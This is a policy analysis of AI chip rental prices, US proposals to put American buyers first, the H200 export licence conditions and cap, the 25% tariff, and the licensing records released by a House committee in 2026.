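Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, so rents measure scarcity more directly than list prices do. In 2026 the rents of old chips rose, although old chips normally get cheaper as faster ones arrive.

Several companies publish indices of GPU rental prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts for the H100, and in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) it described the market of early 2026 as having "high prices, and almost no availability". According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Silicon Data combines about 100 sources, and Ornn arranges rentals as well as publishing an index. Figures from these indices appear in Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, an October article from Asianet Newsable, and two reports on the November declines, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* and IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now*.

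| Chip and index | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | May 2025 to May 2026 | $1.95 to $2.65, up 36% |
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | Year to October 2026 | Up 60% |
| B200 (Silicon Data) | January to mid-March 2026 | $4.40 to $5.04, up 15% |
| H200 (Ornn) | January to October 2026 | Up 160% |
| B200 (Ornn) | January to October 2026 | Up 120% |
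| H100 (Ornn) | January to October 2026 | Up 35% |
| B200, on demand (Ornn) | 8 to 24 November 2026 | Down 8.8% |
| B300 and GB300 contracts (SemiAnalysis) | November 2026 | Down 10% |

The H200's rental price rose far more than the H100's, although the two chips have the same TPP. This is probably because renters now place more value on the H200's better memory.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Ornn, compiled the Ornn figures for January to October. But other evidence also indicates that prices rose. Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20% in the summer, according to the newsletter ARPU. Around the start of December, an Indian cloud company told Mint that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70% (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*). Those increases are relative to prices agreed a year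 earlier, so they are consistent with a fall in November.

### The surplus of late 2026

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. In NOWnews's retelling of the story, one executive said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had recently fallen 30% to 40%. Another had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below the October average. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

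Some of the sellers are AI developers that rented more than they needed, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December. This was an understandable precaution when companies could not be sure of getting chips later. Larger companies have surpluses too. In July, Meta was already planning to sell spare compute to its competitors, according to Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026).

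According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, cut the rent on smaller clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It is also looking for a new customer to rent about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic reportedly will not renew its lease. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027, while Ornn put recent H200 deals at $6.53.

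The indices fell much less than these deals suggest. If Ornn's B200 rent was about the same in early November as in October, it was still roughly double its January level after the decline. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites a TechCrunch analysis that treats this stability as a sign that the wrong companies may hold the chips and that demand may not have fallen. It also cautions that the indices rely mostly on neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, while the biggest cloud providers dominate the market.

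Musk gave another explanation in December, saying that rents were rising for large, well-connected blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, which are less useful for training large models. He gave no prices, and SpaceX profits if customers believe him. But he also said that SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s that were already running, which would be odd in a general glut.

Parekh (2026) suggests in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that new American curbs on renting chips to Chinese companies may also have freed some capacity. If so, government rationing caused part of the fall in rents by removing some buyers from the market.

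### Telling a shortage from misplaced contracts

Chips can be badly distributed as well as scarce, with some companies holding idle chips while others wait. More factories would relieve the shortage, while easier resale would move the idle chips within weeks.

The most useful evidence would be the share of rented chips in use. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* cites Cast AI's finding, from about 23,000 computing clusters, that companies leave 95% of their GPU capacity unused. The article's author works for a firm that sells access to spare chips. The clusters belong to businesses in general, so the figure may be a poor guide to the AI developers that use most of the compute. No comparable public figure exists for those developers.

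The speed of resale would also help. If developers quickly find buyers at close to the index price, the chips were misallocated but still scarce. If the chips stay unsold while their price falls, demand is weaker. 世界新聞網 also reports signs of weaker demand, including data from two companies showing total spending on AI levelling off.

Multi-year rents depend on expected future prices as well as current scarcity. Suppose a chip rents for $6 an hour today, and renters expect $4 next year and $2 the year after. A three-year contract should cost about $4 an hour. If they come to expect $3 and $1 instead, the contract falls to about $3.33, or 17% less, although the chip is as scarce today as before. SpaceX's lower price for H200s in early 2027 fits this pattern. A futures market would make such expectations public, but Newcomer reports that the exchange operator CME missed its planned start date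 of 5 October and still lacks regulatory approval.

Cancelled factory orders would be the clearest sign that the shortage is ending, but neither TSMC nor SK hynix had reported any in October. The evidence so far fits a continuing shortage of new chips alongside a growing number of badly placed rental contracts, though it covers only about four weeks of falling rents.

### Private rationing and government rationing

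Even if a government leaves the chip market alone, TSMC, the memory makers and the cloud companies ration supply. They favour customers with a long record and customers that can pay in advance. A start-up renting 1,000 H100s at $2.65 an hour on a monthly contract would pay about $1.9 million for the first month. A three-year contract at that rate would cost about $70 million, and a 30% advance payment would be $21 million. A start-up or university that could afford the monthly rent might still be unable to pay the advance.

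Officials therefore have to compare their own rationing with both company rationing and a market price. Companies know their customers better than officials do, and they lose money if they choose badly. Private rationing also lets developers correct mistakes, since those with too many chips can usually rent them to somebody else, whereas export licences have to restrict such transfers. But companies have little reason to consider whether a customer will help a foreign military, or whether a research project has value that its budget doesn't reflect.

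If a government gives one buyer priority while factories are full, the manufacturer decides which other buyer has to wait, unless the rules specify which one. Under TSMC's current practice, Apple would probably be among the last to lose capacity, and a newer or smaller customer would be among the first.

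## Putting American buyers first

A government that wants its own companies served first during a shortage has to restrict sales to other buyers. In 2025 a group of US senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American buyers claim chips before a manufacturer could sell them to China. Congress dropped the proposal, but in January 2026 BIS attached similar conditions to licences for Nvidia's H200. Both measures rely on the seller to certify that its exports will not leave Americans short, which is difficult when the chips for both markets need the same memory and factory capacity.

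### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led the introduction of the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) that November, with four other senators. It would have required a licence to sell data-centre AI chips to customers in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there. BIS would have had to refuse any application that lacked three certifications.

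The seller had to certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal by offering them the chips before selling them to China. It would publish a notice and wait at least 15 business days for Americans to ask for some or all of the chips. Anyone who asked would then have 15 business days to take material steps towards completing the purchase. If Nvidia offered 10,000 chips and an American university bought 500, Nvidia could apply to export the other 9,500.

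The backlog test was stricter. The seller had to certify that it had no overdue American orders for the chip, or for a comparable one made with similar processes or supplies. An order counted as overdue if it specified a quantity, a price and a delivery time, and the seller could not fill it within the usual lead time. The seller also had to have no reason to expect the export to create a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for Americans, over the next 12 months. In a shortage, this test would probably have decided most applications. One late American order for a new chip could have blocked the export of an older one, even if no American wanted the older chip.

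The pricing test barred the seller from giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans. Without it, the seller could have sold chips to China at a discount that would also have attracted American buyers.

The bill barred officials from choosing among American buyers, so if a start-up and Microsoft both wanted the chips, the seller would decide who got them. The bill also let approved American companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence if they kept at least half their computing power in the United States. The Diffusion Rule had set the same minimum for American cloud companies.

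### Which countries it covered

Descriptions of the act's reach vary, partly because its text changed. The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contains an amendment that Banks and Warren submitted on 2 September. The amendment required export licences for every country outside three groups that BIS treats more favourably, but its right of first refusal applied only to sales to embargoed countries and to countries that hosted, or intended to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence bases.

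Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025) reported that American buyers would come before even European allies, and that no country could buy chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The September amendment supports neither claim. It included a statement that the United States should deny licences for such chips, but no binding ban. Tom's Hardware may have worked from a different draft, since it listed an extra condition, that foreign buyers not use the chips to undercut American competitors outside their home market. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* lists a similar condition in the version the Senate passed in October.

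Even supporters were inconsistent about which foreign buyers would have to wait behind Americans. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* that Americans would come before buyers "abroad". A month later, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, he wrote that they would come before buyers in "countries of concern". By November the bill covered only embargoed countries, Hong Kong and Macau, so no close ally would have had to wait.

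### Congress drops the act and revives part of it

The Senate passed its version of the annual defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no equivalent, but two members introduced a companion bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), at the end of the month. White House adviser David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop the act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, and Nvidia lobbied against it. By December, sources told Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) that the act would probably not survive negotiations between the two chambers, and the final law left it out.

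Supporters then turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that it would let Congress block individual chip licences by joint resolution. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that the Senate's new defence bill included a version that would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity. Banks's summary mentions neither a right of first refusal nor a pricing test.

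On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill. Huang said he did not know its details.

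### The supply conditions for the H200

Banks says the H200 rule adopted the GAIN AI Act's core principles. Under the rule, BIS requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review to certify, with supporting data, that the United States has enough of the chip. The exports must not delay any existing or new American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. Production for China must also not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

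These conditions cover more kinds of chips than the GAIN AI Act. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) notes that they protect American buyers of phone processors, gaming chips and some memory as well as AI chips, because BIS defines advanced chips mainly by manufacturing process. But unlike the Act, they give American buyers no public notice and no right to claim the chips, and they include no pricing test. They also protect use in the United States rather than American companies, so they may not cover a chip that Microsoft wants for a data centre in Sweden.

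BIS also capped the total TPP of each chip model sent to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that model shipped to customers for use in the United States since it went on sale there. Every chip of a given model has the same TPP, so at most one chip can go to China or Macau for every two shipped for use in the United States.

### How the cap comes to 900,000 chips

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) is the source of the often-quoted figure of almost 900,000. CNAS started with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. The H200 reached customers later, so CNAS assumed that it made up 2 million of these. It then assumed that 85% went to the United States, based on the American share of computing power outside China. The cap for the H200 is therefore

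2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's MI325X adds about 40,000 H200-equivalents, for a total of 890,000. The Institute for Progress made the same calculation with slightly different assumptions.

| Step | CNAS | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold worldwide | 2.0 million | About 2.1 million |
| Share used in the United States | 85% | 75% |
| H200s used in the United States | 1.7 million | 1.58 million |
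| Half of that | 850,000 | 787,500 |
| Allowance for the MI325X | 40,000 | 29,600 |
| Total | 890,000 | 817,000 |

The 85% share seems more suitable, because the 75% is a share of the world's computing power, including China's, and Nvidia could not legally sell the H200 there. The split between H100s and H200s matters more than the choice of share. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, and each extra 100,000 H200s in the worldwide total would raise the cap by 42,500. The Institute for Progress therefore gives a range of up to about a million chips.

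The cap is large on either estimate. The CNAS figure equals about 14.1 billion TPP, nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country license over three years. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level.

The cap does little to protect current American supply because it is based on past sales. Customers in the United States bought most of their H200s in 2024 and early 2025, so the cap would allow hundreds of thousands of exports even if every factory were behind on American orders. Only the other supply conditions address the risk that exports will displace those orders.

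### How to test for displacement

BIS did not publish a method for checking whether exports cause displacement. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress proposed one that treats chips in stock separately from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

For chips in stock, the test is whether at least one American customer would buy them at the price offered to China. Public evidence is mixed. Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and it reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s. But cloud companies' H200s were fully in use, and their median hourly rent rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025. Buyers may have preferred newer chips because those chips do more work with the same electricity and data-centre space.

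Price data are also inconclusive about whether sales to China displace American buyers. Chinese customers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000 each, below American online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, but some large American buyers could apparently pay as little as $17,000 to $19,000. The Institute for Progress concludes that public evidence of displacement from existing stock is weak and that BIS would need Nvidia's private order and price data to settle the question.

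For new chips, the method asks whether three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese and American chips need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
3. Without the Chinese order, the input would have gone into chips for American customers.

The H200 easily meets the first condition. It uses the same eight-layer HBM stacks as Nvidia's newer B200, so Nvidia can move a stack from one product to the other. The H200 also competes, though less directly, with chips that use different parts, because TSMC's 4-nanometre and 3-nanometre production processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. Shifting that equipment takes longer than reallocating memory, so a short production run for China would mostly affect the B200 and other chips with the same memory.

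The second condition also held in 2026, when wafers and memory were scarce. The third is less certain, since nobody can observe what a factory would have made instead. The Institute for Progress relies on the large backlog of American orders and the United States' share of the world's AI computing power, which is about three-quarters. It concludes that all three conditions very likely hold for new H200s.

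It also estimates how much computing power American customers would lose. An H200 needs six memory stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. China would gain about 1.6 billion TPP, while American customers would lose 2.7 billion, or 1.7 times as much.

That is an upper limit for the B200, because it assumes that the supply of memory is fixed and that every stack would otherwise go into a B200. If processor wafers were the only bottleneck instead of memory, the loss would be about 1.1 times China's gain, because a B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 only one. It is also uncertain who would lose out. If Nvidia makes the H200s with capacity it has already booked, its American customers wait longer. If it obtains more capacity from TSMC, Google, Amazon or even iPhone buyers may lose out instead.

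### Nvidia switches production in March 2026

Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s in the first weeks of 2026 to meet Chinese demand. In early March it reportedly stopped because China had not approved the imports, and moved its TSMC capacity to the newer Vera Rubin chips. CNAS notes that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered those chips. Later that month, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production. By November, the company had stopped selling licensed H200s.

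This is the best direct evidence that the two products compete for capacity, since Nvidia treated them as alternatives. It also suggests that the H200s made before the switch displaced other production. At the rate above, their memory would have been enough for up to 187,500 B200s.

The case is weaker evidence of the size of the effect. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different TSMC processes and different memory, so the switch may not have immediately produced more Vera Rubin chips. The account also relies on press reports that cite people familiar with the decision.

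### Objections and replies

Nvidia's main objection to the GAIN AI Act was that there was no shortage. The company told Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia says we never deprive American customers*) that its foreign sales did not come at Americans' expense and that selling the H20 to China had no effect on its other supplies. In a CSIS blog post, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell cites a White House official who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

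Supporters replied that factories could use the same parts to make chips for Americans. Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, argues in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that customers elsewhere would have bought every chip that export controls kept out of China. Events in 2026 support him. Huang himself said in March that Nvidia would be short of chips even with at least $1 trillion of expected sales.

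Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that electricity, rather than chips, was limiting American AI. It cited Amazon's chief executive, who said in October 2025 that the bottleneck might be power but could later move to chips. By May 2026, CNAS judged that the bottleneck had moved to chips. The objection was reasonable when Brookings made it, and it still applies to companies that lack the power to run more chips. It therefore matters more for deciding who should receive freed chips than for whether anyone would want them.

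Brookings also warned that public notices would weaken American sellers, because Chinese buyers would know they could lose any deal at the last minute and foreign rivals would learn about pending sales. The September amendment would have made sellers publish the price and quantity. The Senate's November bill partly answers the objection by letting sellers withhold customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices. The House bill has no such protection. Even under the Senate bill, rivals would learn that Nvidia had chips for sale to China, and Chinese buyers would risk losing them after weeks of negotiation.

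Opponents also feared that American companies would lose foreign markets. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* reports that if American firms retreated from international markets, South Korean companies could gain an estimated $21 billion in sales, European Union companies $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion. Such a retreat would be much broader than the November bill, which covered about two dozen countries. And while American customers are waiting for chips, a seller that loses a Chinese order can sell those chips at home.

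The long-term risk is harder to dismiss, because customers who switch suppliers may not return. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the new bills to a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under weapons export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls, so the increase does not reliably measure their effect.

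American Action Forum's most telling criticism is that start-ups and universities struggle to get chips because of high prices, opaque terms and competition from the biggest cloud companies. The GAIN AI Act would not have changed that. The September amendment mentioned small businesses, start-ups and universities, but the November bill would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones while letting sellers give every claimed chip to their largest American customers.

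### Can a seller honestly certify that there is no displacement?

Exporting H200 chips that Nvidia made before the shortage takes nothing from American customers if Nvidia has offered them the chips at the Chinese price and nobody wants them. Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 would have filled about four-fifths of the 850,000-chip cap.

Exporters of new chips will find it very hard to certify honestly while memory or wafers are scarce. Nvidia can tell from its own orders whether its American customers are waiting. But the foundry condition covers all manufacturers, and Nvidia cannot know what TSMC would have made for Google or Apple with the same equipment. CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly meet that condition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* concludes that applying the rule faithfully would probably block most or all exports, while applying it loosely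 would not address the concerns behind the controls.

"Normal lead times" grow during a shortage, so an exporter could argue that a ten-month wait is normal and that its exports delay nobody. It could also argue that the capacity used for its exports would otherwise have served customers in Europe or Japan. That might be true of a few chips, but it is unlikely for 100,000 because three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

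BIS could make the certification more reliable by approving only chips made before a certain date, which it could check against production records. To approve newer chips, it could ask TSMC and the memory makers whether American customers were waiting for the same inputs. The Institute for Progress has drafted questions for this purpose, and the January rule already lets BIS verify certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by making the Commerce Department responsible for the certification. Unlike Nvidia, officials can question every company in the supply chain, but they would be certifying the effects of sales that their own administration wants to allow.

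## Licences and a 25% charge for H200 chips, December 2025 to November 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is the best-documented case of a government licensing a scarce AI chip, because a House committee published the number of chips exporters asked to sell and the number approved. BIS had approved about a quarter of the requested chips by May 2026. Nvidia delivered only a small part of the approved chips before it stopped shipping in November 2026.

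### From a revenue share to an import tariff

The charge began with a weaker chip, Nvidia's H20. In August 2025 the administration agreed to license it and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the revenue from China. Later that month Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation for the payment, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if geopolitical problems eased, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million.

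Such a payment raises legal problems. The Constitution bars the federal government from taxing exports, and a statute bars BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing export licences, as the Congressional Research Service noted. The Constitution allows user fees, but 15% of sales worth billions of dollars is hard to justify as the cost of processing an application.

The administration charged for H200 sales to China through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but BIS's January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only for shipments from the United States and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. The chips therefore have to enter the country before they can go to China. On 14 January, Trump put a 25% tariff on them under a law that allows tariffs for national security reasons, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced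 AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

The tariff covers chips in two narrow bands. The first, which includes the H200, covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second, which includes AMD's MI325X, covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second. The H100 falls outside both bands because its memory bandwidth is too low.

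This tariff falls mainly on chips that leave the United States, whereas an ordinary tariff protects domestic producers from goods that stay in the country. It exempts most chips that stay, including those for large American data centres, start-ups, research and public agencies. Mayer Brown points out that it also applies to companies that import the chips and resell them to customers outside China. A challenger could argue that a tariff on goods that enter the country only to leave again is in effect an export tax. Nvidia and AMD have the strongest reason to sue, but they depend on the same government for their licences.

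Charging a 25% tariff instead of taking 25% of revenue may also have reduced the government's share, depending on how customs officers value the chips. If Nvidia wants to keep $30,000 per chip, a 25% share of revenue requires a price of $40,000, of which the government takes $10,000. A 25% tariff on an import value of $30,000 adds $7,500, which is 20% of the total price of $37,500.

### Who pays the charge

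The importer pays the tariff but may be able to pass it on to the buyer, depending on whether other customers are waiting for the same chips.

In the earlier example, 100 chips sell for $30,000 each because company B, which values them at that price, cannot get all it wants. Suppose company A, which buys 60 and values each at $50,000, is a group of Chinese firms, and the government takes 25% of the revenue from sales to them. The seller can get $30,000 from B, so it will sell to A only for at least $40,000, which leaves $30,000 after the charge. A still buys all 60. The seller earns the same $3 million as before, and A pays an extra $600,000, which goes to the government.

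If only Chinese firms want the chips, the seller bears the charge. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for China. Suppose Chinese firms compete for a fixed stock of H20s and bid the price up to $12,000 each. The charge does not make the chips worth more to them, so the price stays at $12,000 and Nvidia keeps $10,200 after the government takes 15%.

Nvidia was making very few H200s in December 2025, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). It planned to fill the first Chinese orders with 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Nvidia would have borne much of the 25% charge on those chips if American customers no longer wanted them. Chinese buyers would have borne more of the charge on chips made in 2026, because Nvidia could have put the same memory into B200s for other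 customers.

The few known prices suggest that Chinese buyers paid at least part of the 25% tariff. If the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly asked in China included it, Nvidia would have kept $21,600, still more than the $17,000 to $19,000 that some large American buyers apparently paid.

A charge does little to limit sales if buyers are willing to pay it. In the example, A buys 60 chips with or without the charge. If each of those chips causes $25,000 of harm, a $10,000 charge is too small to change who gets them, and officials still need licences to limit the number sold. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more exports. If exporters had sold, at $27,000 each, every chip that BIS approved by May 2026, the 25% charge would have raised about $6 billion.

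### Auctioning licences instead

In an auction, officials would decide how many chips could go to China and sell the licences to the highest bidders. Suppose they offer 50 licences, each for one chip that costs $30,000 and is worth $50,000 to a Chinese firm. Competing firms would bid up to the $20,000 difference for each licence. That difference, the scarcity rent, totals $1 million for the 50 chips, and the method of granting licences determines who gets it.

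| Method | Government | Seller, above $30,000 a chip | Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licences | Nothing | Shares $1 million with the buyers | Share $1 million with the seller |
| 25% of revenue | $500,000 to $625,000 | Up to $375,000 | Up to $500,000 |
| Auction, with one price for all customers | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The auction raises this much only if Nvidia has to charge Chinese and American customers the same price. If it could charge Chinese firms $45,000, they would bid only $5,000 for a licence, and Nvidia would take the other $15,000.

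Bidding would also discourage exporters and buyers from asking for more than they need, because they would have to pay for what they won. A licence application costs little, so the amounts they request are a poor guide to real demand. But the highest bidder might be the one whose use of the chips does the most harm, so officials would have to screen bidders first. Few bidders might remain, especially if Beijing told Chinese companies how many chips to buy. The ban on licence fees would probably also rule out an auction unless Congress changed the law.

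### What the committee published

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing records for H200s and MI325Xs bound for China. Export-control law lets the committee release such records when it decides that keeping them secret is against the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on the documents, gives exact figures of 3,444,160 requested and 879,868 approved, or 25.5%. BIS compiled the figures on 11 May, when it had approved 21 applications.

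The committee highlighted Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists several other buyers.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | About 150,000 | 17% |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 11% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
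| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Others | About 358,000 | 41% |

Six of the approvals that Mathur lists, three for Nvidia and three for AMD, were for about 75,000 chips each, and together they make up about half the total. The repeated number suggests that officials set a ceiling on each supplier's sales to one customer, which would explain why Alibaba got only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, but J News Network describes a December 2025 application by Nvidia to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. Either one account is wrong or a smaller request replaced that application.

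The AMD approvals seem inconsistent with BIS's cap, which depends on each model's American sales. CNAS estimated that the cap would allow AMD to export MI325Xs equivalent to about 40,000 H200s. The three AMD approvals cover about 225,000 MI325Xs, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H200s. AMD may have sold far more chips in the United States than CNAS assumed. BIS may also have approved more than AMD could ship at once and relied on the cap to limit actual exports.

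Not all of the remaining 2.56 million chips were refused. The committee's two totals do not separate applications that BIS denied from those it returned without action or was still reviewing. For example, Nvidia applied in April to sell more than 40,000 H200s to one company, and the 90-day limit for that application fell after the date of the count. The easier review covers only chips bound for China and Macau, so it did not help Chinese companies that wanted H200s for their data centres in South-East Asia.

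### From approval to delivery

Nvidia had hoped to deliver the first chips before the Lunar New Year in mid-February 2026. Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce Department official told a House hearing that the department had not approved any sales, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that by mid-May about ten Chinese companies had approval but no chips. The approved licences in the committee's documents carry the label "Approved, not shipped".

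In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. They also report that BIS had approved more buyers by then, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, so the total of 879,868 was already out of date.

Nvidia's August forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the following quarter, but the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter, which ended on 25 October. That was 2.2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips and may include models other than the H200.

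At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the number approved by May. The tariff on them would have been $480 million if Nvidia's revenue includes it, or $600 million if it doesn't.

Many more chips may have reached Hong Kong. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $27,000 a chip, 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the reported number of chips is too high.

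Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November. Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on the 17th and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. Huang had resigned five days earlier after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of smuggling Nvidia chips. An analyst told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to want to reassure regulators. The company has since reinstated Huang.

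Commercial reasons would also have been enough for Nvidia to stop the shipments. A Georgetown University researcher said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused to accept the chips. Nvidia could also easily replace the revenue. Kress said the backlog of orders for its newer chips was large enough to absorb the effect of the new American restrictions on its sales.

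### Why the numbers differ

Exporters often ship less than their licences allow. In 2021 the Commerce Department said that companies use only about half of all licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The H200 requests also look inflated, because exporters asked to sell China about 70% more chips than the 2 million H200s that CNAS estimates Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Some companies may have applied for both Nvidia and AMD chips, intending to buy whichever they could get.

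After a sale was approved, the H200 chips still had to clear American testing and customs, and China had to let them in. The committee's records therefore cover what the United States would allow in May, which is much more than China received.

They do not show whether the exports displaced American orders or what buyers did with the chips they received, and both matter more for judging the policy. Even a chip that never left the warehouse may have used memory that another customer wanted. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October although it is on the Entity List.

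When the same committee released licensing data for Huawei and SMIC in 2021, BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could mislead people about its decisions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. BIS had an interest in playing down those figures, but its objection is sound and also applies to the H200 records, since BIS kept approving sales after 11 May.

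### Military links, haste and unclear criteria

The most common criticism concerns the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together received 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says help the Chinese military. Eastland and Ford report that the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025 but did not formally add the other three until June 2026, after a short-lived listing in February. When BIS decided, only Tencent, which received 17% of the chips, had a settled listing. Export prohibitions also come from the control list and the Entity List, not the Pentagon's list.

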